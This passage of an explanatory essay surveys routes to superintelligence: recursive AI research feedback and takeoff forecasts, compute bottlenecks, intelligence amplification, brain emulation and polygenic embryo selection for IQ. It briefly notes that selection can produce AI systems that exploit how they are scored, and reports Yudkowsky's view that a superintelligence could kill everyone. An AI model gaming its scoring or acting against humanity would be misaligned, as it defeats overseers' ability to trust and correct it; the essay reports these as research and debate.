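A small simulation shows how the same search rule can produce both pictures. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, represents possible algorithms as points on a grid, each with a score for how well it searches. At every step, the program moves to the best adjacent point if that point scores higher. Then it checks every point within a certain distance and moves to the best of those. A higher score lets it look further, and its resources also grow by 0.1% a step.

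niplav ran this once on each of 14 grids of different sizes and dimensions. In five runs there was no jump after the first step. In the other nine there were between one and three, and one of these jumps made the program about 16 times as capable. In another run the score went from 11 to 79, 173 and 246 in four steps and then stuck, because the program had reached a peak and saw nothing higher within range. The search rule was the same throughout, so these differences came from the landscapes and the random starting points.

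The landscapes were easy to search, though. niplav made them with a method for drawing artificial mountain ranges, in which neighbouring points have similar heights and almost every point has a useful score, whereas most real programs do nothing useful. On a flat plain with one tall spike, the same program would make no progress until the spike happened to come within range. The code also lets a program with twice the score check roughly four times as many points, which favours takeoff from the start. niplav later commented that they no longer endorsed the post much, partly because the scores were too evenly spread. Still, the model usefully illustrates why estimates of r from past research may not hold in future. They describe the part of the landscape that people have already searched, and the next part may be steeper or flatter.

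### Estimating r

If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r this way in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025), measuring research effort by the number of human researchers. They found that AI software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. If so, the first AI systems able to do all AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months, on the same chips. In a follow-up that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for r and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

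That range includes both an explosion and a fizzle, and it is wide because r depends on how research effort is measured. A common estimate is that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability each year to a third of the previous year's amount. Staff at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, so r is between 1.0 and 1.6 if staff numbers measure effort. If effort instead means computing for experiments, r is 0.92, because the stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

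### When experiments run short of computing

AI researchers need to test their ideas, and the tests use a lot of chips. According to one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a released model. If AI suddenly supplied a hundred times as much research labour with no extra chips, most of the new ideas might have to wait to be tested.

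How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company changes its ratio of labour to computing when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose the two are equally important at first and the amount of computing stays fixed. The standard formula then gives these increases in research output:

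| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

Below 1, computing sets a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. At 1 or above there isn't one.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from wages, computing prices and spending at a few leading AI companies. They got about 2.6 when they counted computing in the ordinary way, but roughly zero when they counted how many experiments on the scale of the newest models a company could afford. The first result would make computing a minor constraint, while the second would mean that it stops an intelligence explosion almost immediately. Which is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they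 need from small experiments, and the price data cover too few companies to settle that.

Computing could also limit progress because some algorithms help only in very large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress had been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version of this limit, a model's capability is its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but quality above the level of the compute adds nothing. With compute at 10, raising quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the company buys more chips. However, researchers may have found algorithms of this kind only because their computing was growing and they had little reason to look for others.

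### A test of whether the loop sustains itself now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, July 2026, revised September) avoids part of this problem by asking whether AI progress would currently accelerate without growth in human staff or computing. Answering that requires knowing how strong each link in the feedback loop is today, but not how it will change later. Whitfill and Wu are among the paper's nine authors, and it describes their earlier estimates of the elasticity as inconclusive.

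The loop has three links. More research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage rise in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if the three multiply to more than 1:

r × (capability from efficiency) × (research effort from capability) > 1

If AI did all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubled the research effort, the last two terms would multiply to 1 and the test would reduce to r > 1. Good argued for an intelligence explosion without applying this test.

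Cunningham and colleagues assume that r is 1, because they estimate that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. They measure capability by score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Research effort therefore has to double for every 4.5-point gain in capability, or rise by about 15% per point.

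Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model had not shown that AI sped up programmers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point. A self-sustaining loop would need 15% per point, or a gain of nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

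The margin is thinner than it looks. The paper also lists a newer estimate, covering every part of the process, that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year. That would roughly double r and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The 9% is also an average, so the recent figure could be higher. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, it would be 17%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising, and don't rule out that the loop will soon sustain itself. In a separate note, METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose".

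Another of their methods gives less support for a self-sustaining loop. Older data suggest that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the same model. How much that adds to total research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Even at the top of that range, this share would have to be about half for the loop to sustain itself. Companies do not publish the share. OpenAI did report in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it could still be small if it started out tiny.

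The paper also separates *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities need to feed back for AI research to accelerate. A feedback loop could therefore produce runaway progress on tasks a computer can score, while progress on judgment, vision and taste stays slow, perhaps because it depends on data the loop cannot produce. That would not be superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, at least until the gains spread. The feedback could also be stronger than the basic model allows, because more capable AI systems earn more money, which buys more chips and data.

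### Cotra's extrapolation

METR's report on Anthropic came out after this calculation and led several forecasters to change their minds. Cotra worked backwards from it to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers:

1. Overall progress is about twice as fast, but training compute has not grown any faster. Better algorithms must make up the difference. If they supplied half of the earlier progress, they now have to arrive three times as fast. Cotra's range is two to three times.
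2. Finding algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two are equally important, doubling the rate of discovery with the same computing takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so it takes more and more labour just to keep up the new pace. After several months of this, AI may be multiplying labour about tenfold.

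Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelvefold with the company's internal models, though self-reports are weak evidence. Under the formula Kwa used, 3.5 times the labour is enough to double the pace of progress. Most of the gap comes from the first and third steps, which that formula leaves out.

A tenfold gain in labour should produce better models sooner, and those models should multiply labour further. If this compounds, Cotra's simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that METR's central estimate is right and that AI caused most of the speedup. Its second step also sets the elasticity of substitution at exactly 1, so limited computing power never caps progress. Finally, it requires gains on the index to keep improving research, including the parts that are hard to score.

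With an elasticity of 0.5, by contrast, extra labour could at most double the rate at which researchers find better algorithms. If AI has more than doubled that rate at Anthropic, the elasticity is probably above 0.5. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly concludes that the METR report counts against the most extreme bottleneck, in which extra labour barely helps, but does not test the more moderate view that computing caps the speedup at several times today's pace.

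Davidson also points out that the acceleration would still need an explanation if AI contributed little to it. If hiring and computing did not speed up either, then the same research effort must be producing more progress than people thought, which would be evidence for a higher r.

### The latest forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes the most detailed forecasts of this kind. It defines a *superhuman AI researcher* as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up, even if those researchers were the best in the world. In August 2026 the group's estimates had barely changed, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had started to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers,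 because nobody knew what length of coding task would amount to full automation of coding.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected one in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. From it they took a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI and combined it with several methods:

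| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 | The recent pace holds, with no further speedup |
| Extend the share of research that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 | The company's own ratings are sound |
| Extend the extra help from each point on the index | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps helping more than the last |
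| Extend staff reports of AI's help | Mid-2028 | The reports are accurate and growth is exponential |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match METR's figure | February 2027 | The model is still sound |

These methods are much less independent than they look in a table. They rely heavily on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report, so an error at one company would shift most of the dates together. The last row has another weakness. Before METR's report, even the version of the model with Kokotajlo's assumptions gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Such an unlikely result means the model itself may be wrong, and keeping only its fastest runs doesn't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.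 All the dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

Other forecasters disagree less than their headline dates suggest. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted their debate, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030.

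Davidson is more cautious than the AI Futures Project and thinks the feedback loop "could still go either way". But even a loop that fades could first bring a burst of progress, because full automation would speed up research at the start. If r is only 0.7 but the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month instead of six, efficiency would rise 32-fold in about ten months. The same gain takes just over three years when efficiency triples annually.

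## The arguments for starting from human minds

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought it very likely that intelligence amplification (IA) would be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone. He wrote that "in humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved", so improving a human mind should be easier than working out what a mind is and then building a machine to match it. He thought IA was already under way, though most of its developers hadn't noticed. He also thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

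The case for IA combines four arguments:

- A general intelligence already exists, so nobody has to discover one.
- People can improve a mind without knowing how to build one.
- Each step is useful in itself, so the work can pay its way.
- Improved people would still have human values.

The argument about values concerns whether the result would be good. It gives no reason to think that IA is more likely to work.

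### Starting with something that works

In 1993, amplifying human minds was the only approach that could start from a working general intelligence. This is less clear now, because under the broad reading of the search proposal, the search starts with language models that already write programs and prove theorems. Vinge's argument still applies fully only to the strict reading.

A working mind is also not necessarily easy to improve. A researcher can copy a language model, change the copy, test it and delete it the same afternoon, but can't do that with a person. Trying to improve a human brain risks harming someone, and if the method involves embryos, researchers must wait about twenty years to see the full result.

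People can improve things they could not build. Teachers do it with children, and farmers bred better wheat long before anyone knew about DNA. This favours IA over designing a mind by hand, the alternative Vinge compared it with, because engineers must understand the mind before they can design one. But it does not favour IA over searching for a mind, because a search does not need that understanding either. DeepMind's researchers, for example, cannot fully explain the learning rule that DiscoRL found.

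### Algernon's Law

Yudkowsky gave the name "Algernon's Law" to the idea that any simple change that makes people much more intelligent probably has a drawback, because otherwise evolution would already have made it. This is a reason to doubt that brains are easy to improve. The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose intelligence rises after an operation and then collapses.

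A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which can change to any of three others, so about nine billion single-letter changes are possible. If our ancestors numbered a million, with 40,000 births a year and 70 new mutations in each child, each possible change would have arisen about once every 3,000 years. A change that greatly raised intelligence without any drawback would therefore have had many chances to spread.

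The law has large exceptions, though. Some of the old drawbacks no longer matter much. The extra food that a bigger brain needs was a serious problem for a hunter in a bad winter but is hardly one for someone who lives near a supermarket. Natural selection also favored traits that led to more children, so it would have removed a mutation that made people better mathematicians but less interested in families. And the law doesn't rule out changes that no mutation could make, such as adding electronics, nor does it rule out combining thousands of variants that each have a tiny effect, as embryo selection tries to do.

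Human evolution may not have reached an equilibrium. Yudkowsky's reading of the fossil record is consistent with the returns to bigger brains still rising when people took up farming. If they were, selection may have left some fairly easy gains unused.

Algernon's Law is therefore a good reason to doubt that a pill could double intelligence, but a much weaker reason to dismiss IA as a whole.

### Tools for making better tools

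Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse, planned useful steps that would also build on each other. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He treated the person as part of a system that also included tools, language, methods of working and training. He thought intelligence was unlikely to be what limited people's effectiveness, so he expected large gains from improving the rest of the system. He saw no reason these gains couldn't match those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

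His strategy was to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to achieve the next. The first prototype would help computer programmers, who could then write better software for the next one. If each version had made its successor easier to produce, the process would have been recursive self-improvement with a person in the loop.

Dan Clemmensen (1998) expected such a loop to run away. In a message to the Extropians list, Clemmensen predicted that the first superintelligence would very likely be one person working with one computer, connected by just a mouse and monitor. The computer would not have to start at a human level, because the person would supply creative direction and recognise strategic patterns. Clemmensen thought that the hardware of 1998 might already be sufficient and that only some of the software was missing. Once somebody wrote it, the person and computer together would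 rapidly improve the computer.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints posts from 2008 in which Hanson tested this kind of prediction against the history of Engelbart's own team. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing, years before most people had seen any of them. Hanson argued that if better tools for making tools could let a small group get ahead of everyone else, this team had an excellent chance of doing so. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson took this as support for his view that progress depends on many small insights, which no small team can supply alone.

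Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's approach could not have led to runaway improvement, but for a different reason. Suppose the designer of a text editor expects it to make writers 20% more productive by saving typing. If the designer has overestimated typing's share of the work tenfold, the real gain is 2%. The rest of the work is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens in parts of the brain that a text editor can't improve. A small team is also limited by how little of its own technology it produces. If it produces only 1% of the technology it uses, making the team 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%.

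Computing as a whole is a better test than one team that lost its funding, because engineers have used computers to design computers for decades. Progress was fast, but it spread, and Yudkowsky pointed out that no company or country had turned this practice into a lasting lead over the rest of the world.

Language models may avoid Yudkowsky's first limit, because they help with the thinking as well as the typing. But as they take over more of the thinking, IA through tools becomes a way of building AI. Clemmensen allowed for this, writing that the superintelligence might eventually choose to separate from its human half.

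### The dispute of 1999

Members of the Extropians list argued about the two routes in July 1999. One member, writing as den Otter, called Yudkowsky's plan to build a superintelligent AI and hope for its goodwill reckless "to the point of being suicidal". Den Otter wanted to develop uploading instead and upload everyone in the project at the same time, so that nobody could get ahead of the others. Paul Hughes agreed in *IA vs. AI* (Hughes, 1999) and wondered why he and den Otter were in a minority.

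Yudkowsky first replied that, if technology kept advancing at the same rate, he expected nanotechnology in 2015, AI beyond the human level in 2020, uploading in 2040 and uploading for ordinary people in 2060. Waiting until everyone could upload together would mean preventing a nanotechnology war for 45 years and stopping anyone from building AI for 40. Den Otter answered that only the first wave of uploads mattered. That would mean preventing war for 25 years and AI for 20, which den Otter considered very hard but feasible.

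Yudkowsky's main reply, five days after the first, made three technical objections. First, human minds are messy and evolved without any need to survive a redesign, so he thought an upload that tried to upgrade itself would run a far higher risk of destructive insanity than a cleanly designed AI. Second, he thought uploading had more prerequisites, because he did not believe anyone could make a faithful upload, or turn one into a superintelligence, without a superhuman mind to help. Third, he argued that a computer able to run 6,000 people would be so powerful that cruder methods, even a simple genetic algorithm or a rerun of Lenat's EURISKO, would already have succeeded on it.

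The genetic-algorithm claim looks wrong, given estimates of how much computation evolution would take. At Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 1.2 million FLOP a second for a realistic neuron, simulating a brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, and simulating 6,000 people would take 6 × 10²⁰. That is about a fifth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, and all of OpenAI's computing power would need a billion years to reach Drexler's total for evolution. If each neuron needed 10,000 times as much computation, a machine that could run 6,000 uploads would still need about half a million years to reach that total. A crude search would not close this gap, though a better-designed one might.

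Yudkowsky's broader prediction, that AI would come before uploading, has held up much better. Language models do skilled work, and nobody has uploaded even a mouse's brain. His dates were less reliable, since the nanotechnology he expected to arrive in 2015 still does not exist.

In August, den Otter found a weakness in Yudkowsky's timetable. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to transform everything within about a year of the first molecular assembler, yet he left 25 years between nanotechnology and uploading. Den Otter argued that if nanotechnology was that powerful, uploading might also arrive around 2020. The criticism was fair, and it shows how much both sides relied on a technology that nobody had built.

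### Copying a brain

Whole-brain emulation takes the idea of improving what you cannot build further than any other form of IA. An engineer might copy a brain accurately without knowing how it produces a thought. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide the work into three parts:

1. Record the activity of neurons in a living brain, ideally while stimulating or silencing some of them to see how the others respond.
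2. Map the wiring of a dead brain. Researchers preserve it chemically, cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.
3. Build a computer model with that wiring and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings. Then connect it to a real or simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

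Here, an *emulation* is a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original, while a *simulation* only has to match the behaviour. Training a chatbot on a person's writing is therefore not a form of uploading. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if you asked it about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

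Brain mapping has become much cheaper and more extensive. The first complete wiring map, of a roundworm with 302 neurons, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron, largely because AI now does much of the tracing. Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain* describes an earlier map of a whole fly brain. HHMI Janelia's *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025) describes a map that also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call this the largest brain map to date.

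| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Cost at $100 per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All | $30,000 |
| Male fruit fly | About 166,700 | All | $17 million |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A small part of the brain | $7 billion |
| Human | About 86 billion | Tiny samples | $8.6 trillion |

The best-known map of mouse brain tissue, which the MICrONS group published in 2025, covers about a cubic millimetre of the area that handles vision. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger.

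To map a human brain for a billion dollars, researchers would have to cut the cost per neuron from today's $100 to about one cent, an 8,600-fold reduction. The cost has fallen 165-fold since the worm map appeared in 1986, and at that average pace the remaining reduction would take about 70 years. Better AI could make it much faster. But the $100 figure comes from fish, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace, so the current cost per human neuron is probably higher.

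Recording neural activity is further behind. By late 2025 nobody had recorded every electrical pulse from even 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect wiring maps to reach ever larger brains while recordings of individual cells still cover only part of each. Researchers would then have to work out how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably. Electron microscopes also reveal little about this chemistry, including the proteins that help determine how strongly one neuron affects another.

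Computing power is less of a problem. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, although with very simplified neurons. The main hardware limits are now memory and the speed of the connections between chips.

Progress on brain emulation may also be slow because so few people work on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide do so directly. Some of the gap between uploading and AI therefore reflects low investment in uploading rather than its difficulty.

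#### Has anyone uploaded a fly?

In 2024 researchers used the earlier fly map to simulate a complete fly brain. When they gave it simulated tastes, it produced the signals that make a fly stick out its tongue, The New York Times (2024) reported. Sebastian Seung, one of the leaders of the mapping project, told the newspaper that mind uploading, at least for a fly, was becoming mainstream science.

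In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed its antennae. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that this fly cannot form memories, because its experiences do not change the connections between its neurons. This is a crippling defect for IA, since an uploaded scientist who could not remember earlier work would get little done.

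After the male fly map attracted wide attention in September, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games and trading cryptocurrency. Patrick Mineault responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run the full path from the senses to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained heavily on one song, made little use of what it saw, and could not play other songs.

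In *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and colleagues, 2026), four neuroscientists at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a roundworm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body. They then used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to translate the worm's nerve signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one. Lifelike walking is therefore almost no evidence that a brain has been copied faithfully. People who want to emulate brains need better tests, and so do people who search for learners, for the same reason.

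#### From an upload to a superintelligence

A perfect upload would be only as intelligent as the person it copied. Running it faster would give what Bostrom called weak superintelligence. Vinge doubted that speed alone would achieve the most important changes, and asked whether a dog's mind that ran for the equivalent of a thousand years would ever reach a human insight.

People can at least do research, so fast uploads might improve themselves. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined uploads that ran 10,000 times faster than people. They would experience about a year of working time every hour and could spend it making themselves faster. But this scenario depends on extremely powerful computers existing before anyone can make an upload. If uploading came first and the early uploads ran at a hundredth of human speed, they would have no special advantage. Yudkowsky did not expect either outcome,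 because he thought somebody would use the same computers to build an AI by brute force.

Uploads would also remove the main practical obstacle to improving people, since researchers could copy an upload, change the copy and compare the two. Den Otter suggested testing upgrades this way in 1999, perhaps on copies altered to lack free will, and did not seem very concerned about how this would affect the copies. An uploading project of this kind would itself be a repeated search over learners, with a human mind as the first candidate.

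### More plausible, or more desirable?

Den Otter and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions. Den Otter mainly argued that people should prefer uploading because an AI might kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied that the choice also depended on how likely each route was to succeed before a war or accident destroyed civilisation. He thought intelligence amplification had so many preconditions that it would have to be far more desirable than AI to make up for them.

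Suppose an IA project has a 2% chance of reaching superintelligence first, and a 90% chance of a good outcome if it does. It then contributes 1.8 percentage points to the chance that things go well. An AI project with a 40% chance of getting there first and a 30% chance of a good outcome if it does contributes 12 points. In this example, IA is far more desirable but far less plausible. People who accept both judgments could still disagree about what to do, because it might be possible to slow the AI project down.

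The argument from human values gives some reason to think that amplifying human minds would be more desirable. Selection can produce systems that exploit the way they are scored, whereas an enhanced person starts with attachments and a conscience that other people already understand. But Vinge had hoped to show that IA was clearly safer and found that he could not. He feared that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", and thought that a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. A person's values could also change as their mind did. Den Otter expected an upload's personality to change dramatically and was not too worried about it.

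Vinge also became less confident that IA was the most plausible route. In September 1998 he ranked the possibilities from most to least likely, while calling it foolish to bet on them:

1. A very sudden takeoff from large numbers of small, networked computers.
2. No superhuman intelligence at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.
3. IA, tied with "Metaman", a gradual merging of humanity and its machines into something like a single organism.

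He thought IA might be slow to develop but explosive once it arrived. He also thought uploading had a special advantage, because it avoids most people's reasons for thinking superhuman intelligence is impossible.

Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI much more drastically. In 1999 he said he would trust an AI more than an upload of himself, and he gave superintelligences a 50% chance of being benevolent. He now expects that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and he wants governments to stop its development by treaty. He has come to support enhancing human intelligence during such a halt, so that more capable people could work out how to build AI safely. His argument is about safety, and it depends on the halt because he does not expect IA to win a race against AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that he was still sceptical when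 a January debate turned to augmenting human brains or merging with AI as the safer path.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, has argued for much stronger enhancement, mainly by genetic methods. He too argues that many more exceptionally able people would improve humanity's chances of handling AI, not that they would arrive before it. A child conceived by such methods in 2030 would turn twenty in 2050, two decades after the date by which Patel now expects superintelligence.

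## What genetics shows about raising human intelligence

Embryo selection is the one genetic method of raising intelligence that parents can already buy, and it works as a small search. A clinic fertilises several eggs outside the body through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The embryos vary because each inherits a different random half of each parent's genes. The fitness measure is a polygenic score, which researchers build by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to estimate how strongly each genetic variant is associated with higher or lower results. The clinic then transfers the highest-scoring embryo to the womb.

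Embryo selection is a tiny search by computing standards. A typical IVF cycle produces about five embryos that a clinic can test, whereas AutoML-Zero tried tens of trillions of programs. Picking one embryo out of ten is a 3.3-bit choice by Ashby's measure. Screening is also expensive. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* puts the price of one company's service at $5,999. According to UC Davis Letters & Science Magazine, The Wall Street Journal found parents paying up to $50,000 for tests that included IQ.

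### How much one round can add

The expected gain, compared with picking an embryo from the same parents at random, is:

expected gain = E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. R² is the share of the population's variance in IQ that the score predicts. The formula divides R² by two because the genetic variance among siblings is about half that of the whole population.

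With ten embryos and an R² of 0.10, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 points.

The best-known estimates, by Shulman and Bostrom, are much higher, at about 4 points for choosing one embryo in two and 24 for choosing one in a thousand. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, notes that they assumed a spread of 7.5 points among the embryos. The formula gives exactly that spread when R² is 0.5, and the gains are then 4.2 points for the best of two, 11.5 for the best of ten and 24.3 for the best of a thousand. Their figures therefore apply to a nearly perfect score, one that captures most of the influence genes have on IQ. Nobody has yet produced such a score.

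Choosing the best of a thousand embryos instead of the best of ten only doubles the gain. A better polygenic score helps more, but its R² has to quadruple to double the gain.

### Early tests

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues made the first serious attempt to test these predictions against data. They built a score from a genetic study of about 235,000 people and tested it on 919 young Greek men, in whom it predicted 4.3% of the variance in IQ. They then paired the men's genomes at random and simulated the embryos each pair might have had. Choosing the top-scoring embryo out of ten gained about 3 IQ points on average, and choosing from five gained about 2.5.

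Any one family's result could differ widely from the average gain. Karavani and colleagues calculated what would happen if average parents selected from ten embryos using a much better genetic score, one that predicted 15% of the variance in IQ. The chosen child's expected IQ would be 106, but the likely range would run from 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100.

The researchers could also check real children, though only for height. In 28 large families whose children had grown up, they looked at whether the child with the highest height score had become the tallest. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that this happened in seven families, compared with about three expected by chance. In five families, the top scorer was shorter than the family's average. The height score predicted 24% of the variance in height, more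 than five times as much as the IQ score predicted for IQ.

Scores also tend to predict less accurately among siblings than among strangers. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the same research group, explains that a score partly reflects people's ancestry and the homes their parents made for them. For example, a variant that is common among parents who fill the house with books will predict their children's test results even if it doesn't affect the children's brains. But all of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same house, so this part of the score can't help the couple choose between them. Scores also predict considerably less for people without European ancestry, because most of the underlying data come from Europeans.

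### What companies now claim

Live Science (2026) names four companies that sell embryo selection by polygenic score: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Nucleus released new models in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's intelligence score uses about seven million genetic variants. It also reports that the score predicted about 19% of the variance among siblings, in a test on some 40,000 siblings of European ancestry from the UK Biobank, a large medical database.

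Nucleus's headline figure is a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest scorers among ten embryos. Parents without the scores would not deliberately pick the lowest, so an average embryo is a better baseline. Against that baseline, the company's own figure is 7.2 points, which is what the formula gives for an R² of 0.19.

Part of the improvement since 2019 may come from how companies correct for error in the tests. Herasight tried its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from the UK Biobank who had taken a reasoning test of only 13 questions. Such a short test measures ability poorly, which makes any genetic score look less accurate than it is. Herasight's score predicted about 13% of the variance within families before correcting for this and about 21% after. Choosing among ten embryos would then give a gain of 5.8 points without the correction, or 7.4 with it. The correction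 is reasonable because parents care about a child's ability rather than the result of one short test, but it makes the answer depend on an estimate of the test's error. Herasight also kept its algorithm secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce the score to check it.

Independent evidence is less favourable. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy within families than Herasight did. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that even the best possible score from this type of genetic study would predict only about 14% of the variance within families, which limits the gain from selecting among ten embryos to about 6 points. An older analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the limit at 9 points. Nucleus's claim lies between these limits, so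 either its score captures something the lower estimate leaves out or the claim is too high.

| Score | R² | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 0.043 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| Herasight, before correction | 0.126 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 12.2 |
| Limit in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | 0.14 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 12.9 |
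| Nucleus's claim, 2026 | 0.19 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 0.50 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 24.3 |

All the gains in the table are calculated from the formula, and real gains would usually be smaller. Not every embryo leads to a birth, older mothers have fewer embryos to choose from, and parents who also select against heart disease have to give up some of the gain in IQ.

Nobody has measured the IQ of adults whose parents chose them as embryos through polygenic screening, because the first such child was born no earlier than 2018. The evidence comes entirely from statistical models and from naturally conceived siblings.

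Even if Nucleus is right, a gain of 7 points would produce more very able people, not a superintelligence. Among 100,000 children of typical parents, about 135 would normally have an IQ above 145. If each of the 100,000 had been selected as the best of ten embryos by Nucleus's score, the number would be about 450.

### Several generations in a dish

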